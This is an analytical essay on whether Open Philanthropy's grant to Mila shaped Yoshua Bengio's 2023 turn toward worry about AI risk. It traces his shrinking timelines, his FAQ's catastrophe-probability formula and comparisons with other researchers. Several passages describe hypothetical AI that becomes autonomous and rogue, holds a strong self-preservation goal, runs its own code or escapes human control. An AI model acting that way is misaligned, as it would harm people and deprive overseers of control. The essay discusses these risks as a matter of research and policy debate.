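- *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), by Krueger and others, is about systems that fail when conditions change. In one test, the color of a handwritten digit predicted its label during training and then misled the system afterward. Ordinary training got 17 percent right in the new conditions and the new method got 69 percent. On three more realistic sets of images, the two did about equally well. The main text names no funder.
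- *BabyAI* (2018) is a set of 19 simulated levels for teaching machines to follow instructions. Even simple tasks took hundreds of thousands of demonstrations, and the paper estimates that learning would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a person could do the teaching. It credits Canadian public funders and the chip company Nvidia.
- Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, trained one network to make small changes to images that would fool another. The resulting attacks worked on networks the attacker had never had access to. Robustness to such attacks is a standard safety topic, but the funding statement lists only other funders.

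### Why acknowledgements miss so much

A professor with several grants can pay a student from one, buy computers with another and cover travel from a third. If Open Philanthropy and NSERC had each paid half of a student's salary, and the student had written one paper on safety and one on translation, there would be no right answer about which grant paid for which paper. The student might thank both funders in both papers, or only the funder that required it.

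Some work that the grant supported surely goes uncredited, since researchers forget to name funders and early versions of papers often leave acknowledgements out. On the other hand, a researcher who lists every current funder will credit the grant with work it had little to do with. Looking only at papers with "safety" in the title would be even less accurate, because it would miss Bengio's consciousness paper, which names Open Philanthropy, and include papers that others paid for.

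Even perfect acknowledgements would not show how much safety research the grant caused. Without the grant, Precup might still have written *Safe Option-Critic* with public money, since it extends her earlier work on options and on prediction errors. The grant might also have freed public money for a safety paper that never mentions Open Philanthropy. And a student who joined a company's safety team without publishing anything at Mila would not appear in any acknowledgement.

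### The funder's follow-up

Open Philanthropy's assessment would be more useful than any of this, because its staff planned to talk with Bengio and should have learned which projects he had started and which he had dropped. As of August 2025, Open Philanthropy's page for the grant had no notes from these conversations, no evaluation of the research and no decision about renewal.

The conversations may have happened even though the notes are missing, because publishing them was optional. The missing renewal decision is harder to interpret, since Naik's database shows no renewal in 2020 either. The advisers may have found too much of the work unpromising, or Bengio may not have asked for more money. The funder did support Mila again later.

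## How ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed Bengio's view in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By the following August, Bengio had called for a pause in training larger systems, signed a warning about human extinction and testified before the US Senate. He says ChatGPT and GPT-4 convinced him that human-level AI could be near. He explained this most fully in his August 2023 essay, and some of that account can be compared with his public statements at the time.

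### How the timeline shrank

Bengio first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its mistakes. He found some incoherent answers and took them as a sign that AI was still far from "system 2" abilities, the slow, deliberate reasoning he had been trying to build into neural networks for almost a decade. Within a month or two, he writes, he "grew more and more impressed". ChatGPT sometimes made things up, but it had largely mastered language and could usually at least appear to reason. It more or less passed the Turing test, in which a person chatting by text tries to tell whether the other party is a human or a machine. On The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023, Bengio said that most AI researchers had expected something like this level of competence to take another 10 or 20 years.

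In early March, the week before GPT-4 was due, Bengio still called ChatGPT a "very small step" scientifically and "mostly an engineering advance" in an online question-and-answer session reported by VentureBeat. He described the excitement around it as a "wake-up call", but the dangers he raised were corporate secrecy, companies taking risks with the public's well-being, and AI as "an instrument of power and profit". Nothing in the article suggests he was thinking about extinction.

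Bengio recalls in the essay that when GPT-4 came out, its progress on system 2 abilities was apparent, and that OpenAI had probably achieved this without changing the basic design, by using more computing power and longer training or better data. In March he had seen the small scientific step as a reason to stay calm, but by June he was drawing a new conclusion from his remark about engineering, and he worried about the next small step. He argued in his FAQ on catastrophic risk that if scale alone had produced so much competence so quickly, minor changes to the algorithms might close the rest of the gap within a few years.

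His own research pushed him the same way. In a podcast interview soon after GPT-4's release, which HackerNoon published as a transcript, he explained what he thought language models lacked. They don't separate knowledge of the world from decisions about what to do with it. People do: Bengio had never driven off a cliff, but he could imagine the result well enough to avoid it. His group was working on *generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, which learn to reason through a series of steps and get a reward if the steps are consistent with what is known. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one high-scoring answer. A GFlowNet should instead produce each answer x with a probability proportional to its reward:

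P(x) ∝ R(x)

If one theory fits the data twice as well as another, the network should generate it twice as often. If a million theories fit equally well, it should be able to generate any of them. Bengio hoped this would let machines represent their own uncertainty. ChatGPT lacked this ability, as it often stated wrong answers with confidence.

He had been working on this approach for over two years. So by the spring of 2023 he saw that other people had mostly solved language, and he thought his own lab might have a method for the missing part, reasoning. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for the Senate that July, he said his work led him to believe researchers "could be close to a breakthrough" on reasoning. Few outsiders shared this reason for alarm. It is also hard to check, because scientists tend to think well of their own projects. If Bengio was overrating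 GFlowNets, he had less reason to shorten his timeline. *The Consciousness Prior*, the 2017 paper in which he thanked Open Philanthropy, came out of the same long effort to give neural networks deliberate reasoning.

In 2023 he described the change in his timeline in several ways:

| Where | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The New Yorker Radio Hour | Human-level AI in maybe 50 years | AI smarter than humans in perhaps as few as 5 years |
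| Bengio's June FAQ | 20 to 100 years | Superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence |
| Bengio's July testimony | A few decades to a century | Human-level AI in a few years to a couple of decades |
| Bengio's August essay | Decades to centuries | Human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence |

Bengio gave the same time range for human-level and superhuman AI, with 90 percent confidence in one case and 95 percent in the other. Nobody can tell those confidence levels apart on a question like this. He had some reason to treat the two kinds of AI as nearly the same, because he accepted Hinton's argument that a machine with human-level abilities would automatically go beyond them. For instance, computers can copy what they have learned to one another at enormous speed, while human speech carries about 39 bits per second. Bengio, who was 59, now expected human-level AI in his own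 lifetime, which he had not expected before.

### From misuse to loss of control

On March 29, 2023, Bengio co-signed an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mila (2023) announced this the same day. Bengio had not written the letter. He told the podcast's host, Craig Smith, that he had proposed changes, that "it didn't happen", and that he had signed anyway. He had little hope that the companies would comply. Smith was surprised that Bengio had signed, because he knew him as a measured man who doubted that human-level AI would come soon.

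At this point Bengio was worried mainly about what people would do with AI. In a post explaining his signature, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he called himself "fundamentally optimistic" and wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. He worried that machines could now pass for people, which made them useful for political manipulation, and that the most powerful systems could concentrate power in a few hands. He thought it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He mentioned AI that causes harm against its programmers' intentions as a longer-term risk that was harder to predict. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", which gives great weight to the far future, and argued that distant, uncertain dangers should not push aside the suffering of people alive today.

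Bengio's view had already changed, but it was not yet the one he is now known for. As late as May 18, the headline of a Fortune article (Bove, 2023) was about his warning that the race between big technology companies threatened "the very nature of truth".

Four days later he published *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), which was mainly about loss of control. Bengio defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system whose behavior could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humanity, and he tried to state the conditions under which one might appear.

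The one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority, which Krueger says he initiated, followed at the end of May. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the heads of other leading AI labs signed it after Hinton and Bengio, according to Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. Unlike the March letter, the statement didn't ask anyone to stop anything, so it was easier to sign for people who disagreed about remedies, including people building the AI systems in question.

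Two things had happened in between, going by the order of events in the August essay. One was Auto-GPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent able to pursue goals on the internet and set itself smaller goals along the way. Bengio was impressed that someone could do this so cheaply. The other was that he started to read more about AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". He seems to have done much of this reading after he signed the pause letter.

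He published the FAQ on June 24. In it he answers an imaginary skeptic's objections, partly to sort out the arguments for himself, because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". On July 25 he testified before a Senate subcommittee with Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He compared giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract, which can't list every circumstance in advance, so the other party may keep to its letter and defeat its purpose. He also told the senators that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years".

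Bengio still worried about misuse. On August 3, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), written for a US advisory committee, he estimated that direct threats to democracy and national security from misuse were one to three years away. His own research changed last. When TIME interviewed him in late August, he intended to move his work toward technical safety but had not yet started.

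### Why a shorter timeline mattered so much

Bengio has described the change as a piece of arithmetic. In the interview with Obsolete, recorded in the autumn of 2023, he said that reading Russell's book in 2019 had made it dawn on him that getting AI to do what people want was not easy. When his timeline shrank, it was like "one plus one equals two". His argument was:

1. Nobody knows how to keep control of an AI system that is smarter than people.
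2. Such a system may arrive within a few years.
3. So people may build one before they know how to control it.

On this account, he had accepted the point about control by 2019, and only the point about timing was new. If human-level AI is many decades away, the conclusion doesn't follow, because researchers have time to find a solution and may even do better to wait. The skeptic in Bengio's FAQ asks whether anyone could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers, and Bengio replies that he "used to think exactly like this". ChatGPT also weakened this argument for waiting, since there was now a working system to study, and over 100 million people were using it.

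It's less clear how firmly Bengio believed in 2019 that the control problem was unsolved. "Started to dawn on me" suggests a vaguer belief than the conclusion in the essay, which he dates to 2023. He may have thought at first that control was difficult, and realized only later that nobody had a method for it. He told Obsolete that ten years earlier, "or even maybe five", he might have said that people would simply build smart machines to do what they want. Five years earlier was 2018, when Open Philanthropy was already funding safety research at his institute. If his rough date is right, he was still not persuaded that control was hard after the first year of the grant.

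In the same interview, he also worried that even if researchers found a safe way to build such systems, somebody might decide not to use it. He said some people want AI that is independent of humans and looks after its own interests, and a machine built that way would be dangerous even without a design mistake. This makes the case for alarm depend less on whether researchers can solve the technical problem, but it still depends just as much on how soon such systems could be built.

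### The formula in the FAQ

In the FAQ, Bengio invited experts to break the risk into parts and put a probability on each of four statements. All four assume that society and its regulations don't change in any relevant way.

- A: Within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system, meaning one that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, at a cost a midsize company can afford.
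- B: If A is true, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- C: If A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
- D: If A is true and then B or C happens, existing defenses will be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

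Writing P_A for the probability of A, and so on, the risk of catastrophe is roughly:

P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D)

The chance that neither B nor C happens is (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C), so the chance that at least one happens is one minus that product. This treats B and C as independent once A is true, but they probably aren't, since people careless enough to allow one would be more likely to allow the other. If so, the formula somewhat overstates the chance of at least one. Bengio offered it as an approximation and recommended averaging over a range of values for each probability.

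For example, suppose P_B is 0.5, P_C is 0.4 and P_D is 0.7. The chance that B or C happens is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the chance that defenses fail is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If affordable superhuman AI arrives within ten years, the chance of catastrophe is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or 21 percent.

P_A depends on the timeline. Suppose Bengio's new range of 5 to 20 years means a 5 percent chance that the system arrives before year 5, a 5 percent chance that it takes more than 20 years, and 90 percent spread evenly in between. Then the chance that it arrives within ten years is 0.05 + 0.9 × 5/15 = 0.35. If we treat his old range of 20 to 100 years in the same way, there is a 5 percent chance of arrival in the first 20 years, and half of that, 0.025, falls in the first ten. The results are:

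- Old timeline: 0.025 × 0.21 ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5 percent
- New timeline: 0.35 × 0.21 ≈ 0.074, or about 7 percent

The risk becomes 14 times as large, although nothing about human malice, alignment or defenses has changed. Someone with much more cheerful assumptions about B, C and D would get smaller percentages but the same fourteenfold increase. (Both values of P_A are probably too high, because statement A also requires that a midsize company can afford the system.)

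The comparison exaggerates the difference by counting only what people learn to build in the next ten years. On the old timeline most of the danger comes later, and the extra decades reduce it only if people use them to make B and C less likely or to build better defenses. Bengio's earlier calm seems to have depended on the assumption that they would.

Statements B and C are both about what "someone" on Earth does, so the risk also depends on how many people have access. Bengio noted that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. In the example, if a great many people have access and each is independently and equally likely to cause B or C, the 0.7 falls to about 0.0012. This helps explain why access came first among the four factors he asked the senators to regulate.

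In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the host, Rob Wiblin, recalled that Bengio had put the chance of disaster at 20 percent in 2023 and asked whether his estimate had gone up or down. Bengio declined to answer because, he said, there was no scientific data from which to calculate such a number. He said only that the probability was far too high for his taste.

### His grandchild and his life's work

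On May 31, 2023, the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never said that. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who, like him, had built their career and identity around bringing something useful to society. He had come to describe his research as racing to close the gap between AI and human intelligence, and he was asking himself whether it still fit his values. That August, he told TIME that the experience was like believing you have acted well all your life and then hearing that you have been building a bomb.

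Bengio's 20-month-old grandson was also "very present" in his thoughts. On his new timeline, human-level AI would very probably arrive before the boy turned 22. Bengio wrote that he could not rationally reject the possibility of catastrophe, nor could he ignore his feelings for the boy and everyone else a catastrophe might harm. Some days he wished he could brush these thoughts away and be as he was before 2023.

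Bengio mentions his grandson to explain why he acted, not as evidence of how soon AI will arrive. In 2019 Bengio had understood Russell's arguments "intellectually", he writes, but he hadn't digested what they meant for him and his career, and he went on with his work. In 2023 he connected the same arguments to an estimate of when AI would arrive, and to a grandson he loved who would be alive then.

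### How far to trust his account

Other people's descriptions of Bengio from before the essay support the claim that he used to have long timelines. Smith introduced him that way in the spring of 2023. Seven years earlier, a LessWrong user commenting on V_V (2016), *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, reported that Bengio believed advanced AI was "far from imminent" but approved of people thinking about its long-term effects. Bengio's public statements in the spring of 2023 show his concerns changing gradually, from misuse to loss of control, much as he describes in the essay.

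GPT-4's role is harder to confirm. In the podcast interview, which took place after its release, he still described ChatGPT as "very weak in terms of reasoning". He had asked it to add and multiply three-digit numbers, and it usually got the answers wrong, even when he told it to work step by step. He doesn't say which version he tested, so he may not have tried GPT-4. But if GPT-4's reasoning had just changed his view of the field, it is odd that he didn't mention it in a long conversation about that subject. He may have recognized its importance only some weeks later. TIME also describes a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, which is more dramatic than the account in the essay, where he starts by looking for errors.

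In 2023 Bengio mostly presented his long timeline as an honest estimate that new evidence had overturned. By 2026 he was putting more emphasis on his feelings. In the 80,000 Hours interview he says he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far off. He had known about the risk of losing control of AI for more than a decade, had read some of the safety literature, and had Krueger as a student. But he was working on making AI smarter, and "you want to feel good about your work". He says reason alone is too weak to overcome a feeling like that, and that it took another emotion, his love for his children.

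ChatGPT is the trigger in both versions, and the psychological explanation was not entirely new in 2026. Bengio had already written in the August essay of "looking the other way", and he told The New Yorker Radio Hour that it is more comfortable to believe that your work is good for humanity. If he simply had the wrong timeline, better evidence about the speed of AI progress might have changed his mind earlier, but if he was using the timeline as an excuse, even good arguments in 2018 or 2019 would probably have achieved little. University Affairs' *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* reports that he sensed trouble even earlier, when his colleagues joined Google and Meta, but took ten years to sound the alarm. The trouble it describes is advertising and political manipulation, so this may have been a different worry.

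Memories of this kind are unreliable. When Wiblin asked Bengio about a remark on loss of control that Bengio had made to The New York Times in 2019, Wiblin first quoted it as "completely delusional and fantastical". Bengio denied using those words, Wiblin corrected himself to "ridiculous", and Bengio thought he had probably been talking about the *Terminator* films. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that ChatGPT came out in 2023, when it was released in November 2022. Anyone can correct these small slips from public records, but nobody can check what Bengio was thinking in February 2023 that way.

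He has also told the story many times, usually to persuade someone. Telling a skeptical colleague or a senator that he shared their view until he saw the evidence is persuasive, and more so with one famous cause than with ten years of conversations. ChatGPT is also easier to remember than, say, a talk with a student in 2018 that made him slightly more willing to take the subject seriously. He might not have noticed the effect of such a talk even at the time. Bengio warns in the August essay that cognitive biases are probably still at work in his own thinking.

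Bengio doesn't mention Open Philanthropy or its grant in that essay, in his post about the pause letter, in the TIME and New Yorker interviews, or in the part of the 80,000 Hours interview where he explains why he changed his mind. The omission is weak evidence that the grant didn't influence him, since no interviewer asked about it. He readily names Krueger and Russell as people who told him about the danger before he was ready to act on it, and he could easily have mentioned the grant too. But people rarely think of funding as something that changes their minds. If the grant influenced him by keeping students who worried about safety at Mila, he would remember the students. The essay ends by thanking 15 people, including Krueger.

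## Whether the grant could have contributed to the change

The grant could have contributed to Bengio's change of mind in four ways, each of which would have left different evidence. He might have learned from the research it paid for, or worked among students who worried about AI. He might have got to know Open Philanthropy's advisers and other safety researchers. Or taking the money might have tied him to the cause of AI safety, either because he needed the funding or because he felt he had taken a side.

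### Learning from the funded research

Research at Mila might have convinced Bengio that control was a hard problem if a student there had trained a system that resisted correction, or had spent three years trying and failing to prevent such resistance. He would have had good reason to mention that work in 2023, when he was trying to persuade colleagues who distrusted speculation. In his August 2023 essay, he instead credits Russell's book and his own reading on safety.

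Bengio was unlikely to learn such a lesson from the two papers that acknowledge Open Philanthropy, one about unpredictable rewards and the other about consciousness. He might have learned more from projects that failed, which would have left no paper. But around 2019, he writes, it "never even crossed my mind to question whether some knowledge could be dangerous". If he was learning anything from safety research at Mila by then, he was not applying it to his own work.

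The grant could also have contributed by speeding up AI progress that later alarmed Bengio. The consciousness paper belonged to his long effort to make neural networks reason, and by 2023 his progress on reasoning was part of why he thought human-level AI might be close. Any such effect was probably small, because he dates the effort to his work on attention, which came before the grant, and three Canadian funders also supported the paper.

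### Students who worried about AI

It is much easier to imagine students changing Bengio's mind than a paper doing it. The grant could have paid a few of them to work on safety, and they could have read the literature, invited speakers and brought the subject up at lunch. Bengio would then have heard the same arguments for years from people he respected, and been half persuaded by the time ChatGPT appeared.

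A similar grant that Open Philanthropy made to Stanford University in the same month suggests how many students the money could have supported. That grant provided $1,337,600 over four years for Professor Percy Liang and three graduate students, or about $111,000 per student per year, including whatever went to Liang himself. At the same rate, Bengio's $400,000 a year would have paid for three or four students, and the full $600,000 for five, though students may well have cost less in Montreal. In a lab with 25 students and five postdocs, even four people working on safety would have made the subject hard to avoid.

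Bengio thanks 15 people at the end of the August 2023 essay. If the grant had supported several of them, this would be good evidence for the students' influence. But his list gives only names, and Open Philanthropy's page on the grant names the professors who received the money but none of their students, so neither shows that the grant paid any of the 15. Some of them may also have arrived too late. The Stanford grant ended in July 2021, and Mila's was equally long and presumably ended at about the same time, so it could not have paid anyone who arrived in 2022. Open Philanthropy's November 2021 grant for research on AI consciousness, which supported postdoctoral researchers and students, fits the dates better.

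Krueger, whom Bengio also thanks, is the person most likely to have influenced him. Krueger was already worried about AI risk when he came to Montreal in 2013, and he was running his safety meetups by the time Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so the grant can't have prompted his concern or started the meetups. It may have helped keep them going, for instance by bringing in students who wanted to attend.

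Bengio knew Krueger best too early for the grant to have contributed much to Krueger's influence on him. He told Obsolete that he supervised Krueger's master's degree and that his colleague Aaron Courville then supervised the PhD. Krueger probably had most of his regular meetings with Bengio before the grant had paid for much, and Bengio was not alarmed by what he heard. Since Bengio could ignore one very determined student because the danger seemed so far away, he could probably have ignored several such students.

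The grant might have mattered once ChatGPT had removed that excuse. In the 80,000 Hours (2026) interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Bengio describes a period when he was concerned but "was hoping that somebody would have an answer for me". He talked to people who thought things would be fine and learned the arguments, but he was still worried afterward. Colleagues who knew the safety literature could have helped him then by explaining why a comforting answer didn't hold up. If the grant had kept two or three such people in Montreal, it could have shortened his search by weeks or months, even if it hadn't changed his opinion at all before November 2022.

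That is the most plausible contribution the grant could have made, though it would have been small. It would be easy to confirm by using Mila's payroll records to find the people the grant supported and asking them whether they had talked to Bengio about safety in early 2023.

### Advisers and other safety researchers

In the yearly conversations Open Philanthropy planned, a skilled adviser might have found the weak point in Bengio's position, his reliance on a long timeline. If so, his views should have started to shift between 2018 and 2021, and he might remember who had talked to him. Open Philanthropy has published no notes of these conversations, and he names no adviser in the August essay.

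Bengio read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* halfway through the grant, after roughly two years of whatever contact it had brought him. He says the book made him more aware of the danger but left him believing that "in balance, we were on a good trajectory with AI research". He thought some adjustments would be enough, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons. The grant's yearly conversations about research projects are unlikely to have changed his views more than the book did.

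The grant might have helped the book reach Bengio, if the safety researchers he met through Open Philanthropy brought him and Russell together. But he would probably have read it anyway, since he had heard Russell speak at Asilomar in January 2017 and come away inspired, and professors often send drafts to other eminent professors.

Open Philanthropy may still have contributed to the book. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), an investigation for the Canadian news site The Logic, reports that Open Philanthropy also funded Russell's research center. If that money gave Russell time to develop his ideas, Open Philanthropy influenced Bengio through Russell's work. The Mila grant played no part in this, because Russell's center would still have had its money if Open Philanthropy had turned Mila down. So one could reasonably believe that Open Philanthropy as a whole had some influence on Bengio, while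 its $2.4 million grant to his institute had almost none.

Open Philanthropy later brought Mila into contact with people who thought about advanced AI in other ways. The 2021 consciousness project was a collaboration with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom had long written about superintelligence. Open Philanthropy also gave Mila $50,000 for a workshop on human-level AI, led by Professor Jacob Steinhardt. The 2017 grant may have helped bring about these contacts indirectly, since a foundation finds it easier to fund an institute it already knows. But the workshop could have affected the 2023 shift only if it was early enough and Bengio attended, and the consciousness project was about whether machines can feel, not whether people can control them.

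### Needing the money, or taking a side

The timing doesn't fit the simplest suspicion, that Bengio came to believe what his funder wanted him to believe. If he had needed Open Philanthropy's approval, he should have sounded more worried while it was paying him, and most worried when it was about to decide on renewal in 2020. But in 2019 he called *Terminator*-style worries ridiculous in The New York Times, and he changed his mind in 2023, more than a year after the grant was due to run out.

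The grant was also a small part of Mila's funding. Google and the Canadian government were both paying for AI research in Montreal, and both wanted the technology to succeed. If scientists took their opinions from their funders, Bengio should have become more optimistic about AI than he did.

Doina Precup arguably had more reason than Bengio to feel dependent on the grant. The Government of Canada lists a research grant to her, *Learning good representations for and with reinforcement learning*, worth C$355,000 from the 2017–2018 financial year to 2022–2023, or about C$59,000 a year. If she and Pineau divided their share of the safety grant equally, she got US$100,000 a year from Open Philanthropy, considerably more than from this federal grant. Any theory that the money changed recipients' beliefs would therefore have to account for Precup's as well.

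Bengio said "It's not money" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, but he was explaining why he had paid so little attention to loss of control before 2023. The remark isn't about whether any funder influenced him later. Fortune (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving now backs his nonprofit, LawZero. One could fairly ask whether this makes it harder for him to change his mind again, but money that came after 2023 can't explain why he changed his mind that year.

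The grant could also have influenced Bengio by leading him to take a side publicly, even if he didn't need the money. People like their beliefs to match what they have done. A professor who has told his students, colleagues and a foundation that AI safety deserves $1.6 million may later find it awkward to dismiss the subject.

But Bengio had taken public positions on AI before Open Philanthropy announced its grant. In January 2017 he told Conn that he would be "much more comfortable with my own technical work" if he knew he was acting responsibly, and that this meant talking to politicians and the media. He thought researchers had some authority and should use it. He had already signed an open letter about autonomous weapons, and he had just signed the Asilomar principles despite his reservations, much as he later signed the pause letter.

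The grant might even have delayed Bengio's concern about AI risk. A director whose institute has a safety budget and several students working on the problem can easily feel that it is being handled. Without the grant, he might have noticed that nobody around him except Krueger was working on it, and worried sooner. There is little evidence for this, or for the idea that taking the money made him more committed.

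### Krueger and the conference as common causes

Krueger and the Asilomar conference could together explain both why Mila accepted the grant and why Bengio was more willing to listen to arguments about AI risk in 2023. If Open Philanthropy had decided against the grant in the summer of 2017, Krueger would still have been in Montreal and Bengio would still have attended the conference.

An invented example with 100 professors of machine learning shows how misleading this can be. Twenty of them have a persistent student like Krueger and have been to a conference like Asilomar, and half of this group become alarmed when ChatGPT comes out. The other 80 have had neither experience, and a tenth of them become alarmed. A funder gives most of its grants to the smaller group, because they are the ones who apply. The grants have no effect on anyone's opinions.

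| | With a grant | Without a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Student and conference | 8 of 16 alarmed | 2 of 4 alarmed |
| Neither | 1 of 10 alarmed | 7 of 70 alarmed |
| All professors | 9 of 26 alarmed (35%) | 9 of 74 alarmed (12%) |

Within each of the upper rows, the grant makes no difference to how likely a professor was to become alarmed. In the bottom row, professors with grants were almost three times as likely to become alarmed as those without, so someone who looked only at that row might well credit the funder. Bengio belongs in the first row, so his having a grant and becoming alarmed is about what one would expect if the grant had done nothing.

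The real case is more complicated because Krueger, the conference and the grant affected one another. The prospect of money may have made Bengio listen more closely at Asilomar, and the grant may have led people in the lab to take Krueger's concerns more seriously. Even if a common cause explains most of the change, the grant could still have contributed. But that contribution should be something neither Krueger nor the conference would have supplied, and so far the only good candidate is the handful of students whose names and funding remain unknown.

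### Scientists who saw the same systems

Geoffrey Hinton is the obvious comparison with Bengio. He helped found the same field, shared the same prize and changed his mind in the same months. When he left Google, he told The New York Times, in remarks quoted by the economist Joshua Gans, that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did. His immediate concern was that fake pictures and text would leave people unable to tell what was true. In the longer term, he feared systems that learn unexpected behavior and run their own code. Bengio's concerns that spring had also begun with misuse and moved on to loss of control.

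Hinton, another eminent founder of deep learning, made nearly the same change without any share in Mila's grant. He had worked with Google for much of the previous decade. His case makes it more likely that Bengio would have made the change without the grant too.

It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy ever funded Hinton in some other way. Brownell looked for links between the funder and the people who were warning about AI, and she reports none for him. But she doesn't mention the 2017 grant to Mila either, so this is only weak evidence that there were none. A grant to Hinton would make the comparison a weaker test of the funder's wider influence, but he would still have come to worry about AI risk without the money for Mila.

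Bengio and Hinton are also less independent than they look. They had known each other for decades, and Bengio relied on Hinton's argument about how quickly computers can share what they learn. Bengio signed the pause letter in March, some weeks before Hinton left Google. If Bengio's example made it any easier for Hinton to go public, then whatever moved Bengio also affected Hinton, and we can't use Hinton's case to judge what would have happened without it.

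Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with both of them, saw the same systems and did not change his mind. Bengio thinks people exaggerate the disagreement. GZERO Media reports his view that he and LeCun both accept that AI could threaten humanity's existence but differ over how soon, and over whether companies can contain the danger. This is Bengio's account of LeCun's position, and he may overstate their agreement because he wants it. If the account is accurate, they disagree about two of the four probabilities in Bengio's FAQ, those for how soon superhuman AI arrives and whether defenses hold.

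Richard Sutton, a Canadian pioneer of reinforcement learning, is a useful case because he knew the safety arguments well. Bengio asked him to sign the pause letter, and he refused. He told Brownell that he had read Bostrom, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, looking for an argument, and had found none. Part of the disagreement may be about values. When the interviewer for Obsolete mentioned that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called it "speciesist" to put people ahead of machines, Bengio replied that Sutton had made the same arguments. A shorter timeline alone would not alarm someone who is content to see machines succeed humanity.

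Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and Sutton could all use ChatGPT and read about GPT-4, but LeCun and Sutton were not alarmed. ChatGPT was therefore not enough by itself, and something about Bengio before November 2022 must have made him more responsive. It could have been earlier influences such as Krueger's warnings, the Asilomar conference and Russell's book. It could equally have been things unrelated to anyone's safety work, such as his temperament, his grandson and his belief that his own lab was close to solving reasoning. LeCun may also have been less alarmed because he worked for a company that was building such systems, although so did Hinton until he resigned. The grant could also have contributed, but there is less direct evidence for it than for Krueger or Russell, whom Bengio names.

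Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup would be better comparisons than any of these men, because the same grant funded them for the same purpose over the same four years. If neither had become alarmed about catastrophe in 2023, it would be harder to argue that the grant had alarmed Bengio. The grant would look more important if both had, though Krueger's meetups might also have influenced them. In 2017, Open Philanthropy reported that both were "interested in working on this agenda". But a professor can be interested in robots that avoid wet floors without expecting an AI catastrophe, so that report doesn't settle the comparison.

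One could also look at the other professors Open Philanthropy funded. It described its Stanford grant as one of a number it planned to make to top AI researchers. If such grants changed people's minds, the professors who received them should have become more worried about AI risk by 2023 than similar professors who did not. But Open Philanthropy picked people who already shared some of its concerns, so this comparison would have the same problem as the table above unless it also accounted for what the professors believed in 2016.

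### Following the money

Brownell's November 2023 investigation makes the case for suspicion in more detail than most. She argues that the open letters Bengio signed were part of a "coordinated and well-funded global effort" to persuade the public and lawmakers that AI might destroy humanity. Open Philanthropy had given significant money to the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the statement on extinction. Open Philanthropy was also paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate and had made at least six grants to researchers at Canadian institutions for work on AI ethics and alignment.

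Bengio's name was useful to this effort. When the Future of Life Institute sought signatures for the statement on extinction, it emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Brena had signed the pause letter because he was worried about jobs and personal data, but he declined to sign the statement. When he learned who had funded both organizations, he told Brownell that the links deserved more scrutiny.

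That seems fair. A rich funder can change a field without bribing anyone, by paying people who already agree with it. After a few years there will be more of them, with better jobs and more students. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell something similar about effective altruism, a movement that urges people to do as much good as they can and has put a great deal of money into AI safety. He said that "academics are always craving funding," and he thought this money was affecting whether junior researchers entered the field and what they worked on.

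Cho was talking about junior academics, but Bengio was one of the most famous computer scientists in the world and could have turned down $400,000 a year without having to close anything. Cho's argument does apply to the students, though. If money draws young researchers into safety, then a safety budget at Mila probably brought more of them into contact with Bengio, and they could have influenced him in 2023 in the way described earlier. Open Philanthropy hoped to draw young researchers into the field when it wrote of a talent pipeline. Cho agrees that money has this effect but is clearly less happy about it.

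People funded to work on AI risk were often worried about it before they got any money. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian group called AI Governance and Safety Canada, told Brownell that books he began reading in 2015 had convinced him that AI risk was the defining issue of his generation. In 2022 he received US$104,000 in two grants from a fund that is linked to effective altruism and gets money from Open Philanthropy. The grants helped him start his organization, but they can't have given him a belief he had already held for years. He didn't object to people questioning his motives, and he described most of the people he had met in the movement as "well-meaning nerds".

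Anthony Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, replied that Open Philanthropy had given the institute nothing since 2020 and that the institute was not affiliated with effective altruism. Bengio also replied by email that his work on the open letters was essential to protect democracy and humanity from AI's immediate and potential threats. He was not affiliated with the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety, and he did not identify as an effective altruist.

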